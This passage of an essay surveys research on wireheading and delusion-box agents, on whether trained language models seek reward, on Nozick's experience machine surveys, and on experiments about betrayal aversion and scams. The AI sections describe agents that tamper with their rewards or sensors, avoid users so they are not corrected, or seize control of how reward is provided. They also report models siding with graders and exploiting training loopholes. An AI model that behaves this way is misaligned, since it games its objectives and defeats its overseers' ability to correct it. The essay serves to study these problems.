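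The knowledge-seeking agent has nearly the opposite aim. Its utility rises as its observations rule out more of the environments it had thought possible. Once it knows about the box, faked observations teach it nothing about the world outside, because they come from a program it wrote and can predict. Ring and Orseau argue that an ideal agent of this kind would not use the box consistently. Its utility also depends on its observations, so a goal about observations doesn't always lead to self-deception. But most people who build an agent want it to do something other than learn, and this one would deliver a parcel, for example, only if it expected to learn something by doing so.

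Some of these agents lose more information than others when they fake their observations. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace what they see, so they can no longer observe the world. The reward-seeker falsifies only one number, its reward, and can still see everything else. An agent that has secured its reward doesn't necessarily become idle. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can alter the agents' code. In a simplified version of it, the ideal reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive, because the only remaining threat to its reward is losing control of the box.

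Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, which means raising one's own reward or success signal directly, without doing what the signal was meant to record. The name comes from a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner, in which rats could press a bar to send current through a wire to the reward centre of their brains, and neglected to eat. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard calls the reward-seeker's use of the box a precise analogy to the rats' behaviour.

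### Scoring the world instead of the evidence

Hibbard had already suggested a repair in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which was for an agent to calculate its utility from its model of the world. The agent would use observations only to learn and update that model. He based the idea on his own motives. He cares whether his dogs are happy, and when they are out of sight he relies on his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. Watching a film changes what he sees, but it doesn't change what he believes about the dogs, because he knows the film is make-believe.

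One of his examples can be described with a lamp in place of his abstract variable. Every four steps, a coin toss decides whether the lamp is on or off, and it stays that way until the next toss. The agent watches the lamp through a camera and has to guess its state one step ahead, scoring 1 if the guess matches the lamp and 0 if not. The agent also has a delusion box that can make the camera show any picture.

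If the agent keeps watching, it can be right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average score is

(3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

If the agent fakes the picture, it soon loses track of the lamp and its average score falls to 0.5, so it rejects the box. An agent that scored its guesses against the picture would accept the box, because it could guess "on", set the picture to "on", and score 1 every time.

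The lamp agent, like the car buyer, values accurate observations because they improve its choices, here by 0.375 a step. But if the lamp followed a fixed pattern, an agent that had learned the pattern could guess perfectly without looking. As Hibbard points out, it would then place no extra value on continuing to observe, though it would also gain nothing from the box.

The lamp agent could take another shortcut and rewrite its own code so that every guess counts as correct. Tomasik (2014) suggests that the appeal of this plan depends on whether the agent judges it by its future values or its present ones. The rewrite is perfect by its future values but bad by its present ones, because an agent that counts every guess as correct has no reason to watch the lamp and will be wrong about half the time. Hibbard proves that an agent that uses its present values will not rewrite its utility function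 if it changes itself only for a strict improvement, discounts the future at a constant rate, and lives in an environment that cannot read or alter its program.

Judging plans by present values can backfire if those values are wrong. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that pushes objects around a grid. Its designers want it to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly pays for rocks and deducts points for diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on squares that change what rocks and diamonds are worth. What it does depends on how it plans:

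- A standard reward-seeking agent makes both objects pay and collects both.
- An agent that uses its present reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that uses its present reward function, but plans as if it will always act on that function, has no reason to avoid the user. It accepts the correction when it comes and collects diamonds.

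The designers would prefer the agent that collects diamonds. But that agent has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents either, so Everitt and colleagues treat the choice as a trade-off between protecting a good goal and letting the user correct a bad one.

### What the repair leaves open

A utility function over a learned model has to pick out the right thing in that model. The designers must write the function before the agent has learned anything, so they can only describe what they care about and rely on the agent to find it. In Hibbard's example, an agent that should keep John Smith healthy has to recognise both John Smith and health. If nothing in its model matches the description, the agent fails or has to keep looking. The designers may also find it hard to check a match, because they may not be able to interpret the model if it is a neural network.

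Everitt and colleagues show the same difficulty in a version of the grid where the agent can stick pictures of diamonds onto its camera lens. A reward based on the agent's beliefs about the diamonds removes the incentive to do this, since the agent knows which diamonds are pictures. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent may be able to gain reward by entering a belief state that the function misinterprets. The beliefs also contain no more information than the agent's past actions and observations, so the observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is done.

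Other people can still deceive an agent that rejects the box, for example by putting a candle under its sensor. The agent's model may also still be inaccurate. In Hibbard's example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair.

A harder problem arises when the agent has to learn what its designers want. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess-playing agent that can either reach a neutral position or lose. It thinks there is a 2/3 probability that losing is worth −1 to its designers, and a 1/3 probability that losing is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 in both cases. Losing therefore has an expected value of

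2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

and the agent should choose the neutral position.

Now suppose the agent can also make its reward sensor read 1, whatever the designers send. If it loses and sees a reward of 1, it will conclude by Bayes' rule that its designers wanted it to lose, because otherwise losing would have given a reward of −1. Losing with a rigged sensor has an expected value of 1, so the agent prefers it. The agent cares about the world and judges outcomes by what it believes its designers value, but it has arranged its evidence about those values so that the easier goal looks like the right one.

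Everitt and Hutter propose forbidding any action that would make the rewards the agent predicts differ from those its beliefs about the goal imply. Those beliefs give a probability of only 1/3 that losing deserves a reward of 1. If the agent rigged the sensor, it would be certain to see a 1, so the rule forbids rigging it. Like the test Skyrms applied to Ulysses and the sirens, the rule excludes changes of mind that the agent could predict.

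Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent following this rule has no incentive to wirehead. In their toy simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a state with a faked maximum reward. Under most settings, the rule left the other agent only states with accurate rewards to choose from. But the proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it requires the agent's initial beliefs about the goal to agree with its predictions of honest rewards. How to guarantee that agreement is an open question. An agent that is learning its goal may also seek evidence too aggressively. Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcibly interrogate the user about their preferences.

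### Whether trained systems seek reward

Each of these agents has the goal that somebody wrote into its definition. Developers of current AI systems have less direct control over their systems' goals. In reinforcement learning, they adjust a neural network so that the kinds of action that earned reward become more likely. Researchers disagree about whether a network trained this way would come to want the reward itself.

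Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would have a reason to interfere with its reward. They consider an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. Suppose its designers send a large reward whenever a room is tidy, and the agent has to work out what pleased them. It may conclude that the tidy room mattered, or that the sending of the reward did. No observation can refute the second conclusion, so the agent has an incentive to take control of how the reward is provided. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his co-authors conclude that, under two assumptions, such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy.

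In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that trained agents probably won't care mainly about reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts litter in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and these were probably about litter and bins. Later the robot learns that the button exists and that it could press it. It has no particular reason to do so, because thoughts about the button never led to reward. If it cares about tidying up, it also has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead of dealing with litter. The lamp agent rejects a rewrite for the same reason, but Turner expects agents to learn such goals without anyone writing them in.

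Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that want high reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training, such as putting litter in bins. Evolution likewise selected for genetic fitness, but people mostly want other things. Some algorithms provably arrive at the policy with the most reward, but the proofs require very thorough exploration. If the same reasoning applied to people, a person's learning process would force them to become a drug addict, even if the drugs were on the other side of the world and they had never tried any.

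These arguments don't contradict Ring and Orseau. Turner accepts that an agent defined to maximise reward would wirehead, but doubts that training produces such agents. In a note added in 2023, he limits the essay to methods that adjust the agent's behaviour directly, without building a model of the world for planning. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagrees with him about how much this leaves out, and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

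In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes considers agents that learn from experience which things lead to reward, then use a model to plan how to get them. For example, a child learns early that eating sweets is rewarding. Years later, the child may learn that certain brain signals predict the same reward. But by then sweets already predict it well, so there is no prediction error left to learn from, and the desire stays attached to sweets. Byrnes considers it possible for an agent to want reward itself, but expects this to be one desire among others.

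The dispute is hard to settle by observation. If a grader (a program or model that scores an AI system's work in training) rewards what the developers want, a system that cares about its score behaves just like one that cares about the task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research separated the two by training language models on invented documents, which led the models to believe that what the grader rewards conflicts with what users or developers want. They then measured whether the models did what they believed the grader rewarded or what the users or developers wanted.

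The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The models often sided with the grader on coding and alignment tasks, and did so more as training went on. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model. On average, its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by 33%, compared with 86% for a copy they had trained to cheat for reward.

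This counts against the idea that thoughts about reward play little part in what a trained system learns. Turner's essay left room for such a result, because he said he had not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model. His litter robot began training without any thoughts about the button, but a language model has usually read a great deal about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about them from the start. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives another reason to expect reward-seeking, the simplicity of the goal. A system that wants reward can aim for it directly, without first working out how a high score would serve some other purpose.

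However, a model that follows a grader's preferences would not necessarily take control of the grader if it could. Language models often game their scores in coding tasks, but mostly by finding shortcuts that satisfy the grader without tampering with it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* comes closer to the delusion box. It describes four training games with loopholes, one of which involved tampering with the reward, and reports that models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Even this doesn't show that the models wanted reward for its own sake, because training strengthens any behaviour that earns reward, including tampering. Turner had recommended keeping the button away from an agent early in training because an agent that pressed it by chance would become more likely to press it again.

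## Whether people would enter an experience machine

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick offered people a choice similar to the one faced by Ring and Orseau's later agents, which could fake their own observations. His machine stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. *Robert Nozick's Experience Machine* (Dreher, 2023) quotes the passage at length. You pick two years of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to pick the next two. While in the tank, you don't realise that none of it is happening. Other people can plug in too, so you don't need to stay outside for their sake.

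Nozick described the machine again in *The Examined Life* (1989). In this version, you enter for life and forget having done so, and friendly, trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers this version because the earlier one had you come out every two years, which distracted some readers. In one test, 9% of the people who refused gave reasons such as how depressing those breaks would be.

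The car buyer needs accurate evidence to get a good car. Inside the machine, your experiences will be good whatever you believe, so accurate beliefs don't help you get them. If people understand this and still refuse to enter, they must want something besides good experiences.

### What Nozick inferred

Nozick expected most people to refuse, and gave three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, the machine would confine them to a reality that other people had made.

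Nozick then imagined a "transformation machine" that could turn you into any sort of person you wanted to be. As *Achievement and Enhancement* recounts, he thought people would be reluctant to use that machine too. He concluded that something matters to them besides their experiences and the kind of people they are.

Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reduces the argument to two premises: entering the machine would not be best for you, and hedonism implies that it would. If both are true, hedonism is false. Nozick thought that people want reality because it matters, and that it would matter even if they did not want it.

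A survey can provide evidence about whether people want contact with reality for its own sake, but it can't settle whether reality makes a life better. Someone who wants such contact has at least one goal about the world, and faked observations would not satisfy them.

### How many people refuse

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the 1974 version to 79 marketing and philosophy students, and 84% refused to enter the machine. Hindriks and Douven used a shorter description in a 2018 study, and 71% refused.

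Refusal was less common in a later survey of 140 American workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk, where 58% turned down a permanent place in a machine (Weijers, 2018, *Experience Machine Experiments*). Weijers asked them to imagine that they had already tried a machine and found it vastly more enjoyable than normal life, with none of the usual health problems. They had to say what would be best for themselves, ignoring the effects on anyone else and assuming that the machines always work.

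In the 2014 study, about a third of those who would not enter the machine refused for reasons that the story rules out, such as a worry that the machine would break down. Excluding their answers still leaves a large majority against entering, about 44 people to 13.

Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested whether philosophers' training protects them from imagining the scenario incorrectly and found evidence that it does not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had made such a mistake in some way, compared with 39% of other people.

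### People who are already in the machine

In Nozick's story, choosing reality also means keeping the life you have. In 1994 the legal scholar Adam Kolber proposed separating the two choices by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this idea in a 2010 paper.

*A Response to The Experience Machine* (Ross, 2022) quotes in full a story by De Brigard. In the story, a Mr Smith comes to your door and explains that someone plugged your brain into an experience machine by mistake, and that a computer program has produced everything you have ever experienced. You can go back to your real life, or stay connected and forget the conversation.

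De Brigard wrote three versions, which differ in what Mr Smith says about your real life. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that the participants were undergraduates with no previous exposure to philosophy. Each version had only 24 participants, so the percentages represent very small numbers of people.

| What Mr Smith says about your real life | Chose reality | People out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
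| Nothing | 54% | 13 |
| You are a prisoner in a maximum security prison | 13% | 3 |
| You are a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco | 50% | 12 |

Writers often quote the 13% on its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, contrasts it with the large majority who refuse to enter Nozick's machine, without mentioning the prison. The comparison is misleading, because a person can value reality a great deal and still not want to spend life in a maximum security prison. The version in which Mr Smith says nothing about your real life is much closer to Nozick's, and in that version a slight majority chose reality.

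De Brigard explained his results by status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Really Matter*, Weijers illustrates the bias with an experiment on three classes of students. One class received mugs, another received chocolate bars, and the third could choose either. About half of the third class chose each gift, which suggests that the students liked them about equally. Yet when the experimenters offered the other two classes a swap, only 10% accepted.

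A follow-up by De Brigard fits this explanation. When Mr Smith added that your real life is not at all like the one you have experienced, 59% of participants chose to stay in the machine.

Still, status quo bias cannot be the whole explanation. If people cared only about keeping what they had, nearly all of them should have stayed in the machine, as nearly all the students kept their mugs. Instead, about half were willing to give up the life they knew for one they knew nothing about, except that it was real. The estimate is rough, since a result of 13 out of 24 is compatible with a true figure from about 35% to 72%. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, also points out that De Brigard's story does not remove the bias, because it makes the machine the familiar option and so the bias now favors staying in it.

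De Brigard has not changed his view. The abstract of his *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) adds risk aversion as a possible influence and mentions users of the virtual world Second Life who find meaning in simulated experiences. Risk aversion would favour keeping one's current life in both stories, because the unfamiliar life is riskier, so it cannot explain why half the students chose to leave the machine either.

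### Choosing for a stranger

In his 2014 study, Weijers tried to remove the status quo altogether. He asked 82 people to advise a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and will forget having chosen. About 55% of participants said he should choose the machine.

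This is about 40 percentage points more than accepted Nozick's offer. Weijers tested intermediate versions to find out where the difference came from. Removing distracting details accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and splitting the stranger's past evenly between the machine and reality for another 12. The even split is the change aimed most directly at status quo bias, but choosing for a stranger may also weaken it, so the bias could account for as much as 24 points.

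The 55% may still value reality. Life in Boris's machine is far more enjoyable than life outside, so they may think that reality is good for him but that he would give up too much pleasure for it. Stevenson argued in 2018 that people answering questions about experience machines are judging trade-offs like this, not which things have value. Rowland finds support for this in De Brigard's figures, since 87% preferred the machine to prison but only half preferred it to Monaco.

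Forty-five percent of participants told Boris to choose reality, even though he would enjoy it much less and never know the difference. But Weijers concluded that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

### Family, friends and duties

People who refuse the machine often mention others. Weijers's participants wrote that they had responsibilities, and one philosopher in Löhr's study said that he or she could not ignore a husband and son. These answers show that people have goals about the world. Someone who wants a son to be looked after will not be satisfied by a convincing experience of looking after him. The answers don't show that entering the machine would be worse for the person who refuses, because a person may have a duty to do something that is worse for them.

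The loss of existing relationships seems to matter a great deal. In his 2018 survey, Weijers made the same offer to another 101 people, but told them that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own, so they would have no more contact with them whether or not they entered one. The share who would enter rose from 42% to 68%.

Weijers took this to mean that reality is worth less without family. Valuing relationships partly means valuing reality, so the two are not entirely separate explanations. Both groups could have enjoyed the company of improved copies of everyone they loved. If participants cared only about the experience of company, it should have made little difference whether the real people were still outside, but it apparently did for about a quarter of them.

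Weijers also found that people who had felt more depressed in the past week, or who were more interested in virtual reality, were more likely to say they would enter. He warned that some of these links may be due to chance, because he had tested many variables without correcting for multiple comparisons. The links would make sense if people compare the machine with the lives they actually have.

Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that produces pleasant feelings but leaves a person's perception of the world intact, and 53% accepted it, compared with 29% for the machine. People may have preferred the pill because it wouldn't cut them off from the world, or just because a pill is more familiar than electrodes, and the comparison can't separate these reasons. Almost half refused the pill even though it would have kept them in touch with the world.

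### Two lives that feel the same

Other philosophers compare two lives that feel identical from the inside, instead of asking whether people would enter the machine. This way, neither life offers more pleasure and nobody has to leave anything behind.

In 1994 Shelly Kagan described a businessman who is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues and community respect him. A second businessman could have exactly the same experiences while everyone around him only pretends to love or respect him, for personal gain. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the two men, but most people judge the deceived man's life to be worse. Roger Crisp in 2006 and Eden Lin in 2016 used the experience machine to make similar comparisons. In Crisp's version, one person writes a great novel and makes important scientific discoveries, and the other has the same experiences in a machine.

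Rowland tested this kind of comparison on 81 Mechanical Turk workers. He rewrote the story about Boris and told participants that Boris would be just as happy and live just as long in the machine as in reality. Seventy-three said that Boris should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The survey was seriously flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that people who thought so should have split about evenly between the two boxes, and that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Most participants who explained their choice wrote that reality matters in itself.

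His point about an even split is weak. Even someone who is 99% sure that reality adds nothing to Boris's life should tick "reality", because there is a 1% chance that it does and no matching reason to prefer the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the freebie problem, because Boris gets reality without giving anything up. The written explanations are better evidence, though people who had to pick an answer may then look for a reason to justify it. Rowland's survey therefore shows which way people lean, but not how much they would give up for reality. Weijers's version is more informative about that, because choosing reality there means giving up a lot of pleasure.

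Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended hedonism against these comparisons in 2014. They argued that when we judge such cases, we confuse what is good for a person with what is morally good. We may rank a life of real scientific discoveries above one in which the discoveries only seem real because real discoveries help others, even if the life is no better for the person living it.

This reply is strong against Crisp's example but weaker against Kagan's. The deceived businessman may run his company as well and benefit as many customers as the one who isn't deceived. Their lives differ in how other people treat them. We might be reacting to those people's dishonesty, which is also a moral matter, but dishonesty seems wrong partly because of what it does to the person deceived.

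### Wanting the truth and wanting what you believe to be true

Even if people care about reality, they may not value true beliefs for their own sake. The deceived businessman has lost his family's love, and he also has a false belief about it. The lost love alone could explain why his life is worse. To test whether the false belief also matters, we would have to compare him with a man whose family doesn't love him either, but who knows it. That man would probably be less happy, so the two lives would differ in pleasure as well as in true belief.

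Most of the surveys don't show whether people object to being deceived or to losing real achievements and relationships, because the machine involves both. People also object to machines that show them nothing false. In 2021 Kelly Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which machines give every sentient being constant pleasure, without any simulated world. Only 5.3% thought it was a good future to aim for. Fear of deception probably doesn't explain that result, but Nozick's point that people want to actually do things might.

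*Red or Blue Pill?* (Arrieta and Bolte, 2023) registers an experimental design that comes closer to separating beliefs from facts. Participants choose for another participant, called Alex, who has preferences about two objects. The researchers vary whether Alex expects to get what he wants, so he can get it without believing he will, or believe he will without getting it. *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* (Arrieta Zefferino) reports results from a choosing-for-others experiment of this kind. When judging a person's welfare, 42% of participants cared only about the facts, 22% only about the beliefs, and 29% about both. The average participant also placed some value on the beliefs being accurate.

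There is therefore good evidence that many people want certain things to be true, and would not be satisfied with only believing them. The evidence that they value true belief for its own sake is weaker, and it does not support the claim that everyone does or that they value it above all else. About half would give up reality for enough pleasure, and a substantial minority seem to care only about how things appear.

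Nozick's critics have suggested that these preferences began as a means to something else. Crisp argues that valuing honesty helped early humans avoid deception and understand the world, which gave them an evolutionary advantage. Matthew Silverstein argues that a desire to keep track of reality tends to make people happier, and that this strengthens the desire over a lifetime. Bramble objects that neither account explains how such a desire produces the judgement that reality is good for people in general.

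Crisp and Silverstein may still be right about where the desire came from. If so, that weakens the case for thinking that reality is valuable in itself, but it does not mean that people now want the truth only for its usefulness. A wife may want her husband's love to be genuine because detecting liars helped her ancestors, and still want this even when a perfect pretence would do her no harm.

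## How people react to being cheated

Losing $100 to a pickpocket costs the same as giving $100 to a fake charity, but Knowable Magazine's *The sucker's dilemma* reports that many people would feel worse about the charity. The car buyer's reasons for wanting an honest mechanic don't explain this, because they concern only the money. To test whether people dislike being cheated in itself, researchers have kept the possible losses the same and varied how they happen.

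### Gambling on a person or on chance

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, offered students in the Boston area a safe $10 or a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. In the trust game, each student had an anonymous partner, who also got $10 if the student played safe. If the student gambled, the partner chose whether they each got $15 or the student got $8 and the partner got $22. Another version kept the same payments to both people, but a draw from an urn decided the result. The simplest version had an urn and no partner.

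Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each student for the lowest chance of getting $15 at which they would take the gamble. The trust game went as follows:

1. The partners privately chose between the even split and the $22. Over the two sessions, 29% chose the even split.
2. The students, who did not know this figure, wrote down their minimum.
3. The experimenters announced what share of the partners in that session had chosen the even split.
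4. Students whose minimum was no higher than this share took the gamble, and their own partner's choice decided what they got. The others received $10.

In the urn versions, the experimenters fixed the chance at 29% beforehand and sealed the number in an envelope. The students couldn't gain by misstating their minimum, because it had no effect on the odds. A student who cared only about average earnings would ask for a chance p at which the gamble pays as much as the safe option:

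15p + 8(1 − p) = 10, so p = 2/7, or about 0.29

| What decided the result | Mean minimum | Median minimum | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn, no partner | 0.37 | 0.30 | 25 |
| Urn, with a partner | 0.32 | 0.29 | 29 |
| The partner | 0.54 | 0.50 | 31 |

The students required a much better chance of the better payoff when a person decided the outcome. With a 0.54 chance of the better payoff, the gamble pays $11.78 on average, so someone who requires at least that chance would turn down some gambles on a stranger that are worth up to $1.78 more than the safe option.

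Bohnet and Zeckhauser explain the difference by a "betrayal cost", a loss that people feel on top of the money. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, show how to express its size. Count $15 as 1, $8 from the urn as 0, and $8 from a selfish partner as −b. If someone's minimum is s for the urn and m for the partner, then

b = (m − s) / (1 − m) = (0.54 − 0.32) / 0.46 ≈ 0.48

So betrayal adds a loss about half as large as the difference between $15 and $8, or a little over $3 if every dollar counts equally.

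The experiment measured the difference between the minimums, and calling that difference a betrayal cost is an interpretation. The students may instead have disliked giving up control, having to judge a stranger, or depending on someone's kindness. Bohnet and Zeckhauser say that their data can't separate these explanations. They favor the betrayal explanation because employers in other experiments paid to punish workers who had accepted a high wage and then shirked. A dislike of losing control would not explain that punishment.

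The partners in this game did not deceive anyone either. They made no promises and sent no messages, so the students had no false evidence to resent. The students may instead have disliked relying on someone who then took advantage of them.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Bohnet and colleagues ran the same games with 688 people in five more countries. Including the original American data, the average minimum was 15 percentage points higher for a partner than for the urn. The difference was 25 points in Oman, 22 in the United States, 16 in Turkey, 11 in Switzerland, 9 in China and 8 in Brazil. It was not statistically significant in China or Brazil, and only marginally so in Switzerland, though each country's sample was small.

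Other researchers have found the opposite, that people are more willing to risk money on a person than in a lottery. In *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011), students at Cornell University could keep $5 or hand it to a partner, for whom it became $20. The partner then returned $10 or kept everything. The experimenters told the students their true chance of having a trustworthy partner, and also offered them a lottery with the same odds and prizes. When the chance was 46%, 54% of the students trusted the partner but only 29% entered the lottery, although both gambles paid less than $5 on average. When it was 80%, 70% trusted the partner and 78% entered the lottery, which is not a significant difference. Only 75 students took part, but *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* (Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues, 2020)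 reports two studies with 841 participants, who were also more willing to take the risk on a person.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning suggest that both results may be right. Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked people to name the conditions under which they would trust somebody, whereas the Cornell students had to accept or reject a particular partner. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer argue that people are reluctant to insult a partner by withholding trust. In another of Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiments, over 60% of participants chose to trust when they already had a partner, but only about 35% did when they would be given a partner only if they chose to trust. People may therefore trust a stranger despite disliking betrayal, because they dislike showing distrust even more.

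Another worry is that the minimums may depend on how good people expect the odds to be. In theory they should not, but *Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability* reports that people state lower minimums when their prospects are worse. If the students expected worse odds from the experimenters' sealed envelope than from their fellow students, they would have stated lower minimums for the urn even without any fear of betrayal.

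Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, used another method with 248 students in Rotterdam. The students bet on how a hidden card was marked, which snack a partner would pick, or what a partner would do in a trust game. For each bet, Li and colleagues found what known chance of winning €15 a student considered equally attractive. Suppose a student finds a bet on an event as attractive as a 40% chance, and a bet against it also as attractive as a 40% chance. These add up to 80% instead of 100%. Whatever the student thinks of the event, the missing 20 points show a dislike of unknown odds, like that of the people who avoided Ellsberg's black and yellow balls.

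Li and colleagues found some dislike of unknown odds for the cards, but none for the snacks or the trust game. However, these were side bets, some of which paid out when the partner was selfish, so losing one may not feel much like betrayal. *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (2025) also accounts for people's beliefs and attitudes to unknown odds, but still finds less trust in humans than in a machine. Software that analysed participants' faces as they decided detected more anger towards human partners.

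Aimone and Houser (2011), in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, study betrayal without comparing a person with a machine. Investors in their game could split $10 evenly with a partner or trust the partner with $30. The partner then either split the $30 evenly or kept $28 and left the investor $2. When their own partner's decision set their payment, 65% of investors trusted, compared with 92% when the payment was set by a decision drawn at random from all the partners' decisions. The odds were the same in both versions, but in the second, an investor who got $2 knew only that some partner had been selfish, not whether it was their own.

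This is better evidence that something about betrayal puts people off, because the risk in both versions came from the same human decisions. It leaves open whether the investors wanted their partner not to betray them, which is a goal about the world, or wanted not to find out, which is a goal about observations. Aimone and Houser note that earlier studies had not separated the two.

### Working less beside a lazy partner

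People may also give up money to avoid being exploited, even when nobody is deceiving them. Knowable Magazine describes one of the first experiments on this "sucker effect". Participants squeezed two rubber balls for 30 seconds and could earn money based on how much air they and an unseen partner pumped. They pumped hard if they believed their partner was less able than them, apparently to make up for it, but slacked off if they believed their partner was able but lazy, and so earned less than they could have.

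Either partner would contribute little, so an agent that wanted only money would have no reason to treat them differently. The participants apparently cared why the partner contributed little. They would help someone who couldn't do better, but they wouldn't do the work of someone who could. More accurate information about a lazy partner would make this reaction stronger, so the sucker effect is not an aversion to false beliefs.

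### Offers that are too generous

Sometimes people refuse a good offer because they suspect a trick. Scientific American's *Phantom Costs Explain Why Some Deals Seem 'Too Good to Be True'* describes ten experiments by the psychologist Andrew Vonasch and his colleagues. In the first, nearly 40% of people ate a cookie a stranger offered them. When the stranger offered $2 as well, only about 20% ate it. Vonasch says people typically imagine that somebody has done something disgusting to the cookie. He calls such imagined drawbacks phantom costs.

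The other nine experiments used online questionnaires, with more than 4,000 participants in total. Participants answered questions about offers such as very high wages for construction work, very cheap flights, and money for accepting a lift home. Beyond a certain point, a more generous offer made people less likely to accept.

This can be a reasonable use of evidence. Suppose that 2% of strangers with cookies have tampered with them, that a quarter of these strangers would add $2, and that only 1% of honest strangers would. By Bayes' rule, the offer of money raises the probability of a bad cookie from 2% to

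(0.02 × 0.25) / (0.02 × 0.25 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

These invented figures show how an extra $2 can make an offer worse. The same reasoning explains why people were more willing to take the cheap flight when they learned that its seats were uncomfortable. Bad seats give an honest airline a reason to charge so little. If people had disliked bargains in general, learning about the seats would not have made them more willing to take the flight. The psychologist Rachel McCloy points out that some people may refuse an offer for another reason, which is that they don't want to be in a stranger's debt.

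### Feeling duped

Vohs, Baumeister and Chin (2007) argue in *Feeling Duped* that people feel duped when they think someone has taken advantage of them partly because of their own decisions. They treat this as the main difference between giving to a fake charity, where the victim chooses to hand over the money, and being pickpocketed. Because their own choices played a part, people who feel duped tend to blame themselves and go over what they could have done differently. This can make them more afraid of being duped again, but it also helps them draw useful lessons.

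The account helps explain why a scam might deserve more thought than a theft. Scam victims learn that they misjudged some piece of evidence, such as a charity's website, and they may make the same mistake again. Someone whose wallet is stolen on a crowded street may learn only that they were unlucky.

Vohs and her co-authors also propose that people differ lastingly in how strongly they want to avoid being a sucker, a motive they call "sugrophobia". People with a lot of it are wary of possible deals, while people with very little may not notice that someone has duped them.

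Much of this is theory, and researchers have measured only parts of it. The criminologist Mark Button and his colleagues surveyed more than 300 British scam victims and found that worry and stress were common. But research by Button and others suggests that the psychological harm generally increases with the share of their wealth that victims lost, so the money matters a great deal too. Vonasch's team found that people who scored high on distrust imagined more phantom costs, which shows that people differ but not whether those differences last.

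In a 2014 study, the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan told participants about a customer who had signed a credit card agreement with unfair terms in the fine print. Most participants blamed the customer for not reading more carefully, although many also said that nobody could reasonably be expected to find such a term. Participants were judging someone else, so this is only indirect evidence that people blame themselves when they are cheated. None of these studies tests whether going over a scam makes people better at avoiding the next one.

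### Guarding beliefs and deterring exploitation

Two explanations of the purpose of these reactions fit different parts of the evidence. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in 2010 that people have mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", which protect them from misinformation. Listeners gain a lot from what others tell them, but speakers often have their own interests, so listeners check whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether a claim fits what they already know. Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's colleagues on the paper, later argued in a book that people are much harder to fool than is commonly thought.

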